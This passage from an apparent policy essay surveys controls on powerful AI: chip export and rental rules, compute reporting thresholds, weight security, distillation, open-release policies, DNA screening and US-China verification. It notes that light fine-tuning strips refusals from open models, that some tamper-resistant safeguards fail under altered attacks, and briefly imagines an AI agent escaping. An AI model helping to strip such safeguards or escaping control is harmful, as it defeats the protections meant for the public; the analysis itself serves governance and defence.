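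Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them in a third country. The American government closed much of this gap in November 2026 with a rule that BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting computers. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will give a company based in China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s.

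Data centres have to find out who owns their customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre won't provide this information, the chip supplier has to presume that the chips are for a prohibited use. The rule also applies to chips already installed, and to customers that train models on behalf of a restricted company.

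The rule is too new to have a record, and the courts may not uphold it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it the authority it now claims. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not on what it is training, so a reckless company based in an unlisted country can rent as much computing power as it can afford. In about five months, 750 H100s could perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that DeepSeek-R1 required. The limit would therefore stop a restricted company from renting enough to train a frontier model, but not a smaller one that might still be dangerous.

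Governments can also require developers to report large training runs. President Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and California's law uses the same figure. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Reporting does little against a developer willing to lie, but regulators learn early what honest developers are building.

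### Why a fixed threshold catches less each year

If better training methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every h months, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations will take 10²⁶ × 2^(−t/h) after t months. For language models, Kembery cites an estimate of 8.4 months for h, with a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 13 months.

| Time after the first model | Compute needed if h = 13 | If h = 8.4 | If h = 5.3 |
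|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 years | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 × 10²³ |
| 5 years | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 7.1 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²² |

On the middle estimate, a developer could match the original model three years later with a twentieth of the compute, and a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not apply to the new model. Regulators could keep up by lowering the threshold by a factor of 2.7 every year, but they would then have to supervise more and more developers, as Toner warned.

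Developers can also improve a model after training it, for example by giving it tools or more time to work on a problem. Kembery reports estimates that such methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, at less than 1 per cent of the cost. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations might then perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Old models therefore remain a concern long after regulators have approved them.

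Kembery expects these trends to lead to a "proliferation paradigm", in which models are smaller, easier to improve and often open-weight, and people can train them without a large data centre. Regulators could miss a dangerous model because it fell below the reporting threshold, its developer did not report it, or somebody trained it in another country.

Training can also be dispersed among many small sites. This was still done only on a small scale in 2024. Akash, a marketplace for spare computing power, offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while a medium-sized AI company might own 5,400. But researchers at Google DeepMind had matched the performance of a model with 1.3 billion parameters using separate modules of 150 million each, which different sites could train with little communication. That November, the company Prime Intellect finished training a model with 10 billion parameters on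 machines spread over three continents. The training took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, less than a sixtieth of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1.

A dispersed project that recruits strangers would be difficult to keep secret, because every participant would know about it. Stopping it would be harder than detecting it, since the authorities might have to act against hundreds of participants in several countries. No publicly known frontier model has been trained this way, and the first AGI would probably need one of the largest clusters of its day. Monitoring compute is therefore most likely to work against the first AGI, and would become less reliable against each later one.

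### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids all controls on training. RAND (2024) identified 38 ways of stealing weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover, and proposed five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
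| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and using a flaw in the software that runs a model, compared with more than 80 per cent for the best-resourced states. It urged developers to keep every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer employees access to them, and pay outsiders to test the defences. Few developers took these measures in 2024, though RAND thought all of them feasible within a year. Some of the measures needed against the most capable states did not yet exist.

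Developers have since tightened their security. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 Financial Times article, reports that OpenAI had installed fingerprint scanners, kept much of its technology on computers not connected to the internet, and blocked every outgoing connection it had not specifically approved. Limiting outgoing data can help a lot because model weights are large files. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, so a thief who could remove only 10 gigabytes a day would need 200 days. A company that sends answers to millions of customers can't easily set such a low limit on all its systems, but it can on those that store spare copies of the weights.

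In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah notes that the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it. But according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic had already acknowledged in August that its security was not good enough against sophisticated insiders or the more advanced state hackers, and claimed that no leading developer had reached the level required. These reports do not show that anyone has stolen a model.

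If the assessment is right, American developers can probably keep their weights from most criminals and terrorists but not from a determined Chinese or Russian intelligence service. Such a state could be behind the frontier by only as long as a theft takes. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, says better security would mean isolating their systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving employees less access. These measures would slow research, so a company in a race has a reason to delay them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do more.

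### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, without access to its weights. OpenAI claimed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had improperly used distillation to build a competing model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

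These are accusations by competitors, but the figures show why the practice is hard to stop. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary customer could easily exceed, so a developer has to recognise that thousands of accounts belong together. Identity checks and usage limits make copying slower and more expensive, but a developer that sells answers to the public cannot prevent it completely.

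### Limits on open release

Until 2026, most withheld models came from American companies. Chinese companies released most of the strongest open models and said little about how they had tested them. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 3.6 per cent, according to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026).

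DeepSeek published a stricter policy on 3 December 2026. It will assess each new model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Inc. Russia describes three levels:

- **L1**: the model is weaker in that area than the best open models. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its normal checks.
- **L2**: it equals or beats the best open models but trails the best closed ones. Publication needs a further risk assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee, and may happen in stages.
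- **L3**: it equals or beats the best closed models. DeepSeek will withhold the weights unless it can demonstrate a sufficient margin of safety.

DeepSeek will test models without the outer protections of its online service, which a downloaded copy would also lack. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that permission to offer a model online will not cover publishing its weights, and that DeepSeek has not yet closed any particular model.

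The policy has no fixed upper limit on danger, because every level depends on what others have released. Once another company publishes a dangerous model, DeepSeek can treat a slightly weaker one as L1. This is in effect a marginal risk test without a fixed baseline, so it might stop DeepSeek from being the first to release a dangerous model, but not from releasing one after another company has. DeepSeek also judges its own margin of safety.

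Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot only reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro models.

These changes followed the export controls that the Chinese government proposed on 16 October. According to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, the draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, agents designed for use in settings such as defence networks, and AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Other advanced models would need an export licence if they took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten best on measures such as performance or use.

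The first of these thresholds would not have covered any Chinese model released by then, and the second would have covered four. ChinaTalk observes that developers could design a model with few enough parameters to stay under the limit, and that they have a reason to hurry out large models before the rule is final, because it exempts technology that is already public. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports involving open-source AI could also get automatic licences. The draft may therefore restrict foreign sales and takeovers more than open release, but it would let the government block the release of a model that alarmed it.

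These limits work only if every developer with a comparable model follows them. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in 2025, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. DeepSeek's policy is a sign that norms are changing, but it applies only to DeepSeek.

### Safeguards that survive publication

Developers could publish weights more safely if the weights were hard to misuse. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is not enough, because a little fine-tuning removes the refusals. Researchers have tried two methods that are harder to undo.

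One safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models of 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered text. They also resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

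This is the best result so far, but the attack was small. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens would take a single H100 about nine hours, by a rough calculation. The test therefore provides some evidence about casual attackers but very little about a group with $1 million to spend. The models could also use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, so filtering is less useful for a model that can search the internet.

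Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. Knowledge about particular pathogens appears in a limited number of texts, whereas a model that can find and fix software flaws already has much of what it needs to exploit them. As GLM-5.3 showed, further training can add hacking skills to an existing base model, so someone might restore the skills that Tencent removed. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving out offensive material is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but that no method can eliminate the risk.

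The other method is to train the weights so that harmful fine-tuning fails or ruins the model. Several teams reported early success with this in 2024. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues then found that some of these safeguards stopped working after modest changes to the attacker's training method. A published safeguard also has to resist every attack invented later. For now, these techniques raise the cost of misuse, but that cost falls as training gets cheaper.

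### Materials, equipment and networks

A dangerous design on a computer does not hurt anyone until somebody makes it. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes how researchers at a small drug company used AI to look for toxic molecules and had a list of 40,000 within hours. Some were known nerve agents, and the model predicted that others would be far more toxic. An attacker with the same list would still need chemicals, equipment and a place to work to make any of them.

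Suppliers can still control materials such as synthetic DNA after developers have lost control of their models. A developer cannot fix copies of model weights that others have downloaded, but a company that makes DNA to order sees every order before filling it and can improve its checks when someone finds a gap. In 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that screening software missed some toxins that AI had redesigned, and the software's makers distributed a patch before the researchers published their results.

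Screening misses DNA ordered from companies that do not screen, and it will increasingly miss DNA that laboratories make on their own machines unless the manufacturers build screening into them. Controls on other equipment are looser. More than 40 countries coordinate their export licences for items such as large fermenters through the Australia Group, but breweries and vaccine factories use similar machines. Licensing officials can often spot an unusual foreign buyer, but they are unlikely to detect secret work inside a legitimate laboratory.

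A government can still regulate critical networks because they are in known places and have owners who are subject to its laws. It can require a power company to disconnect its control systems from the internet, or to require a second person's approval for any remote change to their settings. These measures work whatever model the attacker uses, provided the operator can afford them.

Downstream controls cannot cover every use of an AGI. If an AGI invented a weapon made from unregulated materials, the controls would fail until governments found out. But most people already accept such controls, since pharmacies and chemical suppliers have always had to check some of their customers.

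### What states could verify

States that signed an agreement would need to check on one another. They could count chips in declared data centres, compare the count with manufacturers' records, and look for large undeclared sites by their power use. It would be harder to establish what the chips are computing, because an inspector who could see that might also see commercial and military secrets. No inspection could rule out that a state had kept a copy of a model's weights.

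Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that great powers would accept inspections that went this far. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects mainly regional powers. Secrecy matters even more for AI that finds flaws in software, because a hacking tool, unlike a missile, loses most of its value once the other side has seen it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute.

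The more a state expects to gain from cheating, the more likely detection must be to deter it. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats unnoticed and suffers a penalty P if it is caught, and the chance of detection is q. Cheating benefits the state on average when (1 − q)G > qP, so deterrence requires q to be greater than G/(G + P). Inspectors have to catch more than half of all violations if the gain equals the penalty, and more than 90 per cent if the gain is nine times the penalty. A state that expects AGI to give it lasting supremacy will consider the gain enormous, and might also think it could escape the penalty by winning.

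The state that is behind may want to cheat to catch up, and the leader may cheat because it suspects the other of cheating. Better verification would reassure both. A shared fear of losing control of AGI would also help, because it would make building AGI first less attractive.

So far, the United States and China have agreed on much less than this. Talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly, because the Chinese delegation considered runaway AI a theoretical worry and wanted to discuss export controls. Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser at the time, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese naturally suspect any American proposal to limit a capability of being a trap. The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Their interest in further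 talks revived in 2026, after Mythos appeared.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use their new dialogue to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release, in addition to the channel for warning each other about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

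Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on rented computers took effect. Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xi called for coordination on safety, but Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back. Nothing they announced limits what either country may build or lets one inspect the other. The incident channel could still help if an AI agent escaped and each government had to decide quickly whether the other had launched an attack.

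### Which actors each control could stop

The following judgements assume that governments and companies apply each control seriously.

| Control | Could plausibly stop | Would probably not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, customer checks and reporting | Small states, criminals, terrorists and individuals who want to train a frontier model | The United States and China, or anyone using an existing model |
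| Weight security at level 3 | Amateurs, most criminals and most terrorist groups | Leading state hackers and the most capable insiders |
| Weight security at level 5 | Nearly every thief | A government that takes over its own country's developers |
| Limits on distillation | Copying by small companies and groups | Well-funded rivals |
| Limits on open release | Everyone who cannot train or steal a model, as long as every capable developer complies | States and frontier developers |
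| Safeguards within open weights | Individuals with little money or skill | Groups with expertise in machine learning |
| DNA screening and equipment licences | Individuals, sects and most terrorist groups | States, and insiders at well-equipped laboratories |
| Hardened networks | Individuals and most criminal gangs | Patient state hackers |
| Agreement between states | States that expect others to detect cheating | States that expect AGI to give them lasting supremacy |

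Sects, small terrorist groups and lone individuals cannot train a frontier model or steal one from a well-guarded company, so limits on open release are the most important control on them. If one developer publishes the weights anyway, DNA suppliers and operators of critical networks become the main obstacle. States can get past most technical controls and are deterred mainly by the fear of retaliation or of losing control of the AGI themselves. A government could pass stolen weights to an armed group it supports. The group would then not need chips for training or its own hackers to steal a model, but it would still have to obtain materials for a biological attack or break into a defended network.
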